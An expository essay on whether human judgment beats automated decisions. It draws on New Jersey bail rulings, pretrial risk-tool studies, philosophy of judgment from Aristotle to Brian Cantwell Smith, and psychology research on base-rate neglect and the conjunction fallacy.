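# How well people exercise judgment, and what would show that automated decisions are better

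## Judgment, prediction and decision

Judgment means forming a view on a particular case by weighing considerations that no rule fully settles. A judge exercises it in deciding whether to jail someone before trial, and a doctor in deciding whether to operate. Many people want humans to keep making grave decisions because, they argue, people exercise judgment and machines do not. That argument is partly philosophical, about what good judgment is, and partly a claim about how people decide, which researchers can check against records of past decisions. Psychologists began doing so in the 1950s by comparing experts with simple formulas, and economists, lawyers and computer scientists have since added large studies of courts and clinics.

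### One hearing, four tasks

On 15 June 2017 a judge in New Jersey had to decide whether Hassan Travis, aged 23, should stay in jail until his trial. The New Jersey Supreme Court describes the case in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), its ruling on his appeal and another man's. Prosecutors had charged Travis with first-degree robbery, assault and weapons offences after someone in Newark robbed a man of $25 and shot at him three times. Fingerprints on the victim's car matched Travis's, and the victim picked him out from a set of photographs. Travis denied the crime. He had a job and no convictions, and he had turned himself in.

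The judge also had a Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool for defendants awaiting trial. It gave Travis the lowest score, 1 out of 6, for both his risk of missing court and his risk of committing a new crime. The same document recommended against releasing him, and the judge detained him.

People often use the word judgment for four separate tasks, all of which took place in that courtroom. The first is gathering facts, such as whose fingerprints they were, whether Travis had a record, and where he lived and worked. The second is prediction, which means estimating an unknown fact or future event, in this case whether he would come back to court and whether he would hurt anyone in the meantime. The score put both risks at the bottom of the scale, while the judge inferred a strong motive to flee from the seriousness of the charges. The third is weighing how bad it would be to jail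 a man who would have come back against how bad it would be to free one who would shoot again. New Jersey law settles some of this in advance by presuming release on most charges and requiring prosecutors to show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The last is the decision, a choice of action based on predictions and on how much each possible result matters.

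The separation explains how the lowest possible risk score could sit beside a recommendation to detain. New Jersey's tool has two layers. The scores measure risk. A second document, the Decision Making Framework, turns scores and charges into a recommendation, and for first-degree robbery it recommends against release whatever the score. According to a judiciary report that the New Jersey Supreme Court quoted, this layer reflects the risk "that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate". So the recommendation was no forecast that Travis would run. It was a choice of values that officials had made about robbery cases in general, before anyone had heard of him. The court went on to rule that a recommendation resting only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence. (Travis had by then pleaded guilty to second-degree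 robbery.)

### What an algorithm can take over

Prediction is the natural part to automate, but a risk score supplies only some of the prediction a decision needs. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that such a score estimates what will happen if the court does not intervene, but not what will happen if it does. Cash bail might prevent misconduct by one defendant and make no difference to another with the same high score. Intervening just because a score is high ignores whether the intervention would work and what its drawbacks are.

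Facts are mostly inputs to a risk score. The other man in the New Jersey case, Jonathan Mercedes, scored 5 and 6 out of 6 on a drug charge, partly because someone had recorded a "pending charge" against him. The trial judge examined the basis for the scores and decided that the entry was wrong, and the higher court agreed. The calculation could not have caught the mistake. But the judge also made errors. He treated two earlier drug convictions as one and seems to have given little weight to nine missed court dates, and the higher court sent the case back to him.

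People can notice facts about a case that a database lacks. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 bail cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they computed the full set of small decision trees (short chains of yes-or-no questions) that reproduced the rulings about as well as any such tree could. The rulings that every tree in the set got wrong made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the court papers for a sample of these rulings and found that every mismatch came from a data error, charges from outside the county, or a detail of the case missing from the data. After they excluded all such rulings, small trees matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions.

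That is decent evidence that magistrates respond to facts an algorithm would miss. It doesn't show whether they respond well, because the trees predict what the magistrate will do, not what the defendant will do. The human advantage also depends on the setting. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from the organisation that supports the tool, says that besides the score, judges typically have information about the strength of the evidence, family ties, housing and mental health, and hear arguments from both sides. In the Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges had almost none of this. They made the first bail decision without a hearing, from a paper file in which the officer's account of the arrest was a paragraph or two long.

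In the weighing step, an algorithm can apply the same weights every time, but someone has to supply them. The PSA's scores follow the same formula in every jurisdiction, while each jurisdiction writes its own framework for turning scores into recommendations. Choosing is the easiest step to automate, since it can take just one line of code, such as a rule to detain everyone who scores 4 or more. An automated decision in this sense is one that a formula, algorithm or AI model makes without a person choosing in the particular case, although people chose the rule earlier for all cases.

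### Three arrangements, three kinds of system

A court can therefore leave the decision to a person, automate it, or give a person an algorithm's advice and let the person decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared all three in Dane County, Wisconsin. They randomized whether the judge received the PSA's recommendation in 1,891 first-arrest cases before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature. The PSA never decided a case alone, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case, so they could work out limits on how well it would have done.

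When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 284 of 943 cases. In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge required only a signature; in the other 89, it was the reverse. When the judge saw the recommendation, the decision still differed from it in 232 of 948 cases. The advice did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. In Utah, by contrast, the judge imposed cash bail where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of the cases decided without the tool. Both states used the same scoring formula, but the local frameworks, defendants and judges differed, so a finding that the algorithm is harsher or milder than people applies only to one place and its local choices.

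The word "algorithm" also covers quite different kinds of tool. The PSA is a scoring formula. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out its nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, past convictions and missed court dates. A pending charge counts towards all three outcomes the tool predicts, while a missed court date from more than two years ago counts towards only one. The designers drew on about 750,000 past cases, but the points are now fixed and public, and a clerk could add them up by hand. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most risk tools in use are of this older type.

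A trained statistical model learns its weights, and often its structure, by searching for the version that makes the smallest errors on past cases. It can pick up patterns that a points table misses, but the evidence is mixed on whether it predicts crime better from the short lists of facts that courts record. People's choices also affect its predictions. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) trained three types of model on Pennsylvania court records to predict who would miss court. Defendants in jail nearly always appear because they are in custody, so the records do not show what they would have done if free. The researchers tried five ways of filling this gap, from assuming that all of these defendants would have appeared to assuming that none would. The choice of assumption sometimes changed the predictions more than the choice of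 model type.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read a case file and give an answer with reasons. It can do some of the fact-gathering by drawing details from a police report that nobody has coded into a table, though it still depends on what the report contains. It can also make prediction hard to separate from weighing. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the PSA's inputs for each arrestee and told it to assign cash bail if the risks were "too high", without saying how high that was. The model returned a 0 or a 1 with an explanation, so each answer included a judgment about how much risk was tolerable. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's. Llama 3 is far behind current models, but a stronger model given the same instruction would also have to set its own threshold.

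### Two kinds of error and the line between them

Any of these arrangements will produce both false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a defendant whom the court detains, or burdens with cash bail, although he would have returned to court and committed no crime if released. A false negative is a defendant whom the court releases and who then misses court or commits a crime. A score only ranks people by risk, so somebody must choose the threshold above which the court acts. Raising that threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

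In an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 180 would miss court if released (18%, about the rate in the Wisconsin trial). A score sorts them into 500 low-risk people, of whom 40 would miss court; 350 medium-risk people, of whom 80 would; and 150 high-risk people, of whom 60 would. The last three columns show the total harm, counting each false negative as 1 and each correct decision as 0.

| Whom the court detains | False positives | False negatives | Harm if a false positive counts 1 | Harm if it counts 1/2 | Harm if it counts 1/4 |
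|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 180 | **180** | 180 | 180 |
| High risk only | 90 | 120 | 210 | **165** | 142.5 |
| Medium and high risk | 360 | 40 | 400 | 220 | **130** |

The predictions are the same in every row, but each weight leads to a different policy. If the two errors matter equally, the court should detain nobody, because even in the high-risk group most people would come back. Suppose a person's risk is p and a false positive counts w times as much as a false negative. The expected harm is then w × (1 − p) from detaining him and p from releasing him, so detention does less harm only when p is above w / (1 + w). That threshold is a half when w is 1, a third when w is 1/2 and a fifth when w is 1/4. Better data will improve the estimate of p but cannot determine w, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative and not empirical.

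The same weight can determine whether a person or a machine is judged to decide better. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the evidence favoured the judge over the PSA once an unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed court date. When the outcome was a new violent crime, the evidence favoured the judge at weights of 0.35 and above. Below those thresholds the data were inconclusive, and the evidence did not favour the PSA at any weight they tried. For someone who thinks one violent crime is as bad as twenty unnecessary bail orders (a weight of 0.05), the trial does not show whether the judge or the PSA decides better.

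### Two questions that come apart

Evidence that people fall short of the standard set for judgment does not by itself show that they do worse than an automated system, though it is easy to draw that conclusion.

Courts have a version of the standard. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. S.N.* (2018) holds that a judge who orders detention must consider all the relevant factors, leave out irrelevant or impermissible ones and make no clear error. The defendant, S.N., was charged with sexually assaulting his stepdaughter. He was fifty, employed and without a criminal record, and he scored 1 out of 6 on both risks. The trial judge detained him almost entirely because of the charge, and treated his dual Canadian citizenship as a flight risk although he had lived in New Jersey nearly all his life. The higher court found this an abuse of discretion. Stemen and Griffin's *Some Observations*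 reports that in four Illinois counties before a 2023 reform, bail hearings typically took four to six minutes, and judges left little to review because they gave no reasons for between 49% and 88% of their decisions. After the reform, detention hearings had median lengths of 10 to 30 minutes and judges always gave reasons, so how far people meet the standard depends a good deal on what the law requires.

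The judge fell short of the ideal in S.N.'s case, but this does not show that automated decisions are better. The tool's framework had also recommended against release, and the judge cited that recommendation as one reason for detaining him. If the court had automated the decision and followed the recommendation, S.N. would still have stayed in jail.

A judge might also weigh every relevant factor, give honest reasons each time and survive every appeal, yet still be worse than a nine-factor formula at predicting which defendants will return to court. The legal standard concerns the judge's reasoning in a single case, not how many released defendants returned. Reviewers who examine one case at a time will easily miss errors in the same direction across hundreds of cases, or the fact that two judges would treat the same defendant differently.

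The answer to the second question can also change whenever someone builds a better automated system, even though the judge's record against the standard stays the same. Outperforming the PSA or a language model from 2024 is little evidence of how the same judge would compare with the models of late 2026.

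## The ideal of judgment and the argument from it

The case for keeping people in charge of grave decisions relies on an ideal of judgment that Aristotle described in the fourth century BC. Immanuel Kant explained in 1781 why rules could never fully replace judgment, and in 2019 the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith used the ideal to explain what he thought AI lacked.

### Where the ideal comes from

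In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle called the ideal of judgment practical wisdom (*phronesis*), a reasoned capacity to act well in matters of human good and harm. He distinguished it from science, which proves things that could not be otherwise, and from craft, which aims at a product. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general truths. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anybody healthy, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome probably will. People learn particulars from experience, so Aristotle thought a young person could be a good mathematician but not practically wise.

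Practical wisdom also needs good aims. Aristotle used "cleverness" for the ability to achieve whatever aim one has chosen. Wicked people can be clever but not practically wise, because wickedness distorts their view of what is worth aiming at. In a bail hearing, a clever judge could predict what a defendant will do and find a way to prevent it. A practically wise judge would also weigh the harm of jailing him against the harm of letting him go.

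Aristotle's *Of equity*, a chapter of the same work, explains why laws are not enough. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is always right, so they write what holds for most cases, knowing it will sometimes be wrong. When an exception turns up, a fair judge should decide as the lawmakers would have if they had foreseen it. Aristotle compared such a decision to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of each stone.

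Kant showed why lawmakers could never finish writing the exceptions into the law. If a rule requires courts to detain anyone who is a serious flight risk, somebody has to recognise whether a particular defendant is one. A second rule could define a serious risk as a strong motive to flee combined with weak local ties, but somebody would then have to recognise weak ties, and a rule for that would also need applying. Wherever the rules stop, someone must apply the last one without a further rule. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instruction. A doctor, judge or politician can know all the rules of the profession and still apply them badly, because they lack either the talent or practice on real cases.

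This regress rules out a complete set of written instructions for people and machines alike, but it doesn't show that only a person can apply a rule without a further rule. A trained model sorts new cases using weights learned from past examples, without a written rule for each step of recognition, and Kant himself thought that examples sharpen human judgment. A Kantian can reply that the model merely sorts, because applying a rule means understanding that the case falls under it. That may be right, but the argument then depends on what understanding is and no longer on the regress.

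People who write instructions for AI now face the same problem as lawmakers. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares judges with AI models, asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how to act in truly new situations. Some researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have begun to borrow from the law, for instance by basing a model's decisions on precedents.

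Smith's version of the ideal is the most demanding. He held the University of Toronto's chair in artificial intelligence and the human from 2018 until 2025, the year he died, according to the university's *In Memoriam*. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished judgment from reckoning, his word for manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. In an abstract for a talk, he defined judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and added that it must be accountable to the situation. He thought that both the older AI of logical rules and the newer AI of learned patterns only reckon, and that faster processors and more data would not change this.

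Judgment in this sense requires a system to direct itself at the world, not just at its data about the world, and to go by the world when the data don't match it. Something must also be at stake for the system, so that it cares about being right. In Smith's essay, a coffee cup seems to leap two inches into the air. Smith would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had knocked the desk, and he would look for the mistake. The New Jersey judge who examined the "pending charge" behind Jonathan Mercedes's risk score did something similar, while the formula added points for whatever the record contained.

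Another example of Smith's appears in Keer (2022), *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, a review of his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in a slot, and a trickster swaps the stick just before it does. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick, and it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant. Yet Smith also wrote that judgment is something like *phronesis*, involving prudence and even virtue. Keer finds it hard to pin down an idea that covers both keeping track of objects and being virtuous. The difficulty is real, because many people who never confuse two objects are neither wise nor just, so a court could not decide whom to trust using only an account of how minds keep track of objects.

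### The argument and its gaps

Set out in steps, the argument from judgment is:

1. Some decisions require judgment.
2. People exercise judgment.
3. Machines do not.
4. So people should make the decisions that require judgment.

Aristotle and Kant give good reasons to think that rules cannot settle every case. But a decision might "require" judgment either because it would turn out badly otherwise, or because the people it affects have a right to another person's deliberation, whatever the outcome. That right concerns what decision-makers owe people, not how well they decide. Researchers can test whether decisions turn out badly without judgment, but the existence of exceptions does not show that they do. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An official who may depart from it spots eight of the ten exceptions, but wrongly treats twelve ordinary cases as exceptions.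 She makes fourteen mistakes (those twelve, plus the two exceptions she missed), while following the rule every time would produce ten.

It is also unclear which decisions belong on the list. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith gives no way to tell tasks that need judgment from those that need only reckoning. Much of the thinking people do at work is closer to reckoning than to judgment, and more tasks may come to look that way once machines do them well. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, would reject the division altogether and treat moral decisions as difficult calculations.

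The claim that people exercise judgment has a different problem, because it can mean either that people are capable of judgment or that the person deciding a given case will use it. Aristotle made this distinction when he asked whether the good life lies in having virtue or using it. He observed that someone asleep can have a good state of mind but accomplish nothing, and that the crowns at the Olympic Games go to people who compete, even if stronger people are watching.

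Great judges and the ordinary good sense of adults who look after children show that people have the capacity for judgment. But the capacity alone means only that a person could bring judgment to the decision, and the conclusion depends on whether people use it. Smith is careful to write that humans have judgment "at their best" and that human thinking should aspire to it. Pamuk argues that this is not enough to justify always keeping a human in the loop. That would require knowing how often people use the capacity well, what happens when they don't, and whether those failures are worse than a machine's.

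### A tired official, an expert and a machine

An official who has to approve 200 files by the end of the day may sign them unread. She could exercise judgment if she had more time, but she has not done so here. If an algorithm wrote the recommendations, everything except the signature is automated, and if a junior clerk wrote them, the clerk made the decisions. She is not a safeguard against badly wrong files either, because she would have to read a file to find out that it was wrong. The argument from judgment gives no reason to prefer her signature to a machine's output, since neither involves judgment, but it does give a reason to send her fewer files so that she can judge each one.

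An experienced nurse may often be right that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say how she knows. Aristotle advised paying attention to what experienced people say even when they cannot prove it, since experience has trained their eye. But he also held that good deliberation involves reasoning, and that someone who reaches the right answer through a false step has not deliberated well. Nobody can distinguish a trained eye from a lucky guess in a single case, but it is possible with a record over many patients. A machine that cannot explain itself can also have such a record.

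So anyone who trusts the nurse because of her record needs some other reason not to trust the machine. One plausible reason is that people have a rough idea of how years on a ward teach a nurse what to notice, but much less idea of which patterns a model has learned. The same record may therefore be weaker evidence that the model will be right about an unusual patient. But this is a concern about reliability, which hospitals could check by testing both on unusual patients.

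Finally, suppose a machine gives the same answer as a wise judge in every case anyone has tried. Aristotle thought that people who act justly out of ignorance or for some ulterior reason are not just, even if they do everything a good person should. By that standard the machine has no judgment. But a defendant waiting for a bail decision gets the same result from the machine as from the judge, so a defender of the human judge has to identify what the machine's decision lacks.

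One answer is that a machine that doesn't care will stop agreeing with the judge once a case is strange enough. Smith's essay illustrates this with childcare. A child who has let a catastrophe happen might protest that she did everything she was told, but people leave children with adults because adults should notice what nobody thought to mention. This is a good reason to test machines on odd cases and not to be impressed by agreement on routine ones. The claim is still a prediction about the machine's answers, and it could be false. The other answer is that even if the machine always agrees with the judge, something is missing because no person deliberated. This goes back to what decision-makers owe people. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), an article on legal standards, separates the two issues. It examines whether models can approximate people's judgments about negligence, consent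 and the meaning of contracts, and treats whether AI should judge people at all as a larger debate.

### Smith's contrast and large language models

Smith wrote his book before ChatGPT, and its readers disagree about whether its argument still holds for LLMs. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026), a tribute by a computer scientist who knew him for 30 years, argues that it does. Mitchell grants that reckoning has produced gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex code and fluent conversation. But she thinks Smith is still right that no approach to AI has begun to wrestle with judgment. Smith thought that dividing the world into objects and properties was a central achievement of intelligence, and LLMs get that division ready-made from human writing. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but Mitchell thinks they have no self for which anything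 is at stake. She adds that AI cannot yet reliably handle what lies outside its training.

How well a model copes with new situations is an empirical question, and the answer can change with each generation of models. The claim about stakes is much harder to test. Smith expected reckoning systems to become astonishingly powerful, so no success at a hard task would count against his theory. But this also weakens the argument from judgment, because if no level of performance is evidence that a machine has judgment, then its lack of judgment is not, on its own, evidence that it will perform badly.

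Pamuk also worries that someone who redefines judgment every time a model meets the old definition will always be able to say that machines lack it. Views of arithmetic changed in a similar way. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people took great feats of mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but once machines could calculate, it became common to dismiss arithmetic as mindless.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the premise about machines directly. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, and they criticise sceptics who say it is "just" some simpler kind of thing. If they are right, a common argument that machines can't judge fails. It wouldn't follow that ChatGPT judges well, because a complete cognitive agent can judge badly, as Aristotle's clever but wicked man does.

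*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), which tests LLMs against the professional judgment of city planners, draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to suggest a different obstacle. Planners belong to institutions and keep renewing their expertise through practice, while models learn from a fixed snapshot of data, so AI's limits might come from its place in the world as well as its computing ability. The fixed snapshot seems the lesser problem, since a planning office can give a model its current files. It is harder to make a model a member of an institution, but the suggestion is tentative, and the paper doesn't establish how much worse a plan would be without that membership.

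Mitchell also shares Smith's fears that people will rely on reckoning where a situation needs judgment, and that machines will impress people so much that they come to expect reckoning from one another. A lawyer who commented on her essay sees the first happening in legal practice, where AI tools invent case references and attorneys don't check them. The complaint about the tools is fair, but the attorneys could have exercised judgment and didn't, much like the official with her 200 files.

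Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, develop the second fear for managers and business schools. They argue that people who mistake reckoning for judgment may let reckoning take over, and that this would impoverish morality. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they write, officials in some countries kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic costs of restrictions. In others, figures such as the virus's reproduction rate and hospital capacity determined the measures. Because governments let the figures determine the measures, the example also shows that people can reckon without judging. Pamuk makes the historical version of this point, arguing that calculation was displacing judgment in modern politics long before machine learning.

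### Unfair comparisons and fair ones

Much of the disagreement comes from unfairly comparing an ideal version of either people or machines with an actual version of the other, so that the ideal side wins whatever the facts are. For example, someone might compare a judge who reads every page and weighs every consideration with a nine-factor formula and a faulty database. Someone else might compare a judge who has six minutes per hearing with an algorithm that has complete data and weights everyone accepts.

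*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes close to the first mistake. It describes human judgment as a "value-infused commitment" that combines an understanding of causes with emotion, identity and moral purpose, and an LLM's judgment as a probability distribution over the next word. This compares what people do when they think well with the mechanism of a model. A judge's brain would sound just as far from moral purpose if it were described as cells passing electrical signals. The paper also argues that people are accountable because their errors affect their own livelihoods and relationships. But in a bail hearing, the most serious consequences fall on the defendant and possible victims, and a judge who jails someone who would have returned to court will usually never find out.

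A fair comparison would test real people and real machines on the same kinds of case, with the information, time and workload each would have in practice. It would score both by the same standard, including how much each type of error counts, and would cover rare cases as well as routine ones. It would also take into account the checks on each, such as appeals from a judge's ruling or audits of an algorithm. The Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment met several of these conditions, since it compared a working judge with a tool in real use on the same arrests.

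Even a fair comparison goes out of date, because people's working conditions change as well as the technology. Bail reform in Illinois gave judges longer hearings, so a researcher who compared them with a machine before the reform would have underrated what they could do. Comparing an ideal person with an ideal machine is also useful because it gives people who train judges or build models something to aim for, but a court cannot use it to choose between the judges and machines available now.

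### Holding people to the ideal

A defender of human decisions can accept all of this and reply that the ideal still matters, and the capacity for judgment is still worth having, because people who fail to use it can learn from the failure. Smith described judgment as something people try to instil in children and a standard they hold adults to. A colleague can tell the tired official that she should have read the files, and the official can see that she did wrong and read the next one properly. The New Jersey Supreme Court held a judge to this standard when it found that he had abused his discretion in jailing S.N. A formula cannot recognise its mistake and will repeat it unless a person changes the formula. Moser and colleagues point out that values enter a calculation only as fixed inputs, which suggests that the calculation cannot question them.

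This is a better defence than the original argument because it doesn't depend on people usually living up to the ideal. But mistakes that can be corrected may still go uncorrected. Although S.N. appealed and won, a defendant whose case nobody reviews gains nothing from the judge's ability to accept criticism. Reviewers also have little to criticise when judges give no reasons, as was common in Illinois before the reform. Smith took complaints about the state of public debate as a sign that people still remember the norms of judgment. Pamuk is not reassured, because the case for always keeping a human in the loop weakens if people regularly violate those norms. How much it weakens depends on how often they do so and how much harm results, which only records of actual decisions can show.

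People can also hold machines to the ideal. The New Jersey court did so when it limited how far judges may rely on the tool's recommendations. When officials fix a flaw in a formula, the fix applies to every later defendant, but when one judge learns from a mistake, other judges may not.

The defenders are right that somebody has to understand the ideal and notice when decisions fall short of it, and that a formula can do neither. That is a good reason for people to set the aims, examine the results and hear appeals, but it does not show that a person must make each initial decision. LLMs complicate the argument because they can revise a decision in response to criticism. *Epistemological Fault Lines* treats a model's defence or revision of its decision as more statistically plausible text, and perhaps it is. Even so, the next defendant benefits only if the revised decision is better and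 the improvement carries over to his case. That needs to be checked for a judge who has just accepted a criticism as well as for a model.

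## Standards for calling a judgment good

Measuring how often people judge badly requires a normative standard, meaning a rule or ideal for good judgment. Psychologists, philosophers and courts use at least four such standards, and the same decision can meet one and fail another.

### Four standards and one diagnosis

Suppose a doctor works in a screening programme where 1% of the women have breast cancer. The test detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy women. One woman tests positive. The doctor tells her she has an 85% chance of cancer and refers her for a biopsy, which finds a tumour.

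Judgments are coherent if together they obey the rules of logic and probability, and choices are coherent if one set of beliefs and aims could explain them all. The doctor's judgments are incoherent, because anyone who accepts the three figures for the programme must also accept a chance of about 9%.

Accuracy means agreement with the facts. In this case the doctor does well, since the woman did have cancer and 85% was closer to the truth than 9% would have been. Over many cases the doctor would do badly, because only about nine of every 100 women who tested positive and heard "85%" from her would have cancer. The doctor is poorly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur.

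The quality of the process depends on how the doctor reached her view, including which facts she gathered and how she weighed them. Her process was poor because she ignored how rare cancer is among the women she screens. The New Jersey Supreme Court applied this type of standard in S.N.'s case when it checked whether the judge had considered every relevant factor.

The last standard is how well a judgment fits the limits and surroundings of the person making it. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may do well to follow the rule "refer every positive test" without calculating anything. By this standard her referral was good, even though the number she gave was badly wrong.

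Coherence is convenient because a researcher can test it without knowing the right answer. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, used it to study how LLMs handle insurance claims because he had no credible list of correct choices to compare them with. But it is a weak standard, since a judge who thinks every defendant has a 99% chance of fleeing and a 1% chance of returning is coherent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) explain in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside random sampling, probability theory only restricts how probabilities relate to one another and does not determine how likely an event is. An automated system could be coherent by giving everybody the same score, so its coherence is little evidence that it decides well.

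The usual test of whether choices are coherent is whether they maximize expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that seem to violate it. In a well-known version, most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u(x) is the value of x dollars and u(0) = 0, preferring the certain sum implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), while preferring the 33% chance implies the reverse.

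Helzner reports that a large replication in 2020 confirmed the choice patterns that Kahneman and Tversky had found. He also notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi could explain the Allais choices as consistent by dropping the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. So people reliably choose this way, but whether it is a mistake depends on which theory of rational choice is right.

### The base-rate problem

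Psychologists call the doctor's mistake base-rate neglect, because she overlooked how common the disease is in the group she tests. The figures come from Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, a note for doctors by a psychologist who has spent decades on this problem. Bayes' rule gives the chance of cancer after a positive test. It divides the chance that a woman has cancer and tests positive by the total chance that she tests positive:

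(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9.2%

The calculation is easier with 1,000 women in place of percentages:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 women who test positive, nine have cancer. The test is fairly good, but there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer, so false alarms outnumber detected cancers by about ten to one. In a clinic where 10% of the women have cancer, perhaps because their doctors had found a lump, a positive result on the same test would mean a 53% chance of cancer. The formula can't determine which group a particular woman belongs to, and deciding that can take judgment.

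Gigerenzer gave the problem to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. The right answer is about one in ten, but 60% answered 80% to 90% and another 19% answered 1%. Doctors could therefore have told one woman that she very likely had cancer and another with the same result that she almost certainly didn't. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, he reports that 21% understood the chances before the training. He then taught the group to turn the percentages into natural frequencies, which are counts of people like those in the table, and 87% could work out the answer by the end. Because he taught the method and changed the format together, the result doesn't show how much the format alone helped.

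Other studies isolate the format better. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians were right 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students improved from 7% to 45%. The gain was smaller in a meta-analysis of different groups, cited by Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (2026). The share of correct answers there rose from about 4% to about 24%.

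The benefit of natural frequencies is one of the better-replicated findings in this field, although about three quarters of people still fail to solve Bayesian problems presented this way. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found one reason: many people given counts convert them back into probabilities before calculating.

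Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to handle events as people meet them, one at a time, and so are not built to process percentages. Their critics think counts help because they make it easy to see which group is part of which. Fenwick and colleagues point out that training and diagrams also help, and that some people solve the problem in percentages without any help.

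Under either explanation, a doctor's error rate depends partly on how a hospital presents the numbers and what it teaches its staff. Comparing doctors with software by giving both a page of percentages would underrate doctors whose laboratory reports already include the counts.

### Linda the bank teller

The conjunction task tests coherence without arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the combination cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance,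 and that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57% still rated the combination as more likely. When they asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the combination. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% of them still made the mistake.

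Medical expertise did little to stop doctors from judging two symptoms together more likely than one of them alone. In one problem, internists ranked by likelihood the symptoms that a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, while shortness of breath is typical. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Misreading doesn't seem to explain this, since 60 of the 62 doctors asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too.

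The same error could matter in court. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. Students whose list said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked that conclusion as more likely than other students ranked the killing alone. A lawyer who adds a guessed motive can make a story more convincing, even though added details can only make it less probable.

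The best objection to drawing large conclusions from the Linda problem is that small changes to the experiment reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman themselves asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, and 65% gave the second a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that mild incentives reduced the errors and that letting people consult one another reduced them dramatically, especially in groups of three. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions.

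That is a good reason not to treat 85% as an estimate of how often jurors or doctors make the error at work. It is less reassuring about a judge who decides alone from a file that doesn't prompt her to count cases.

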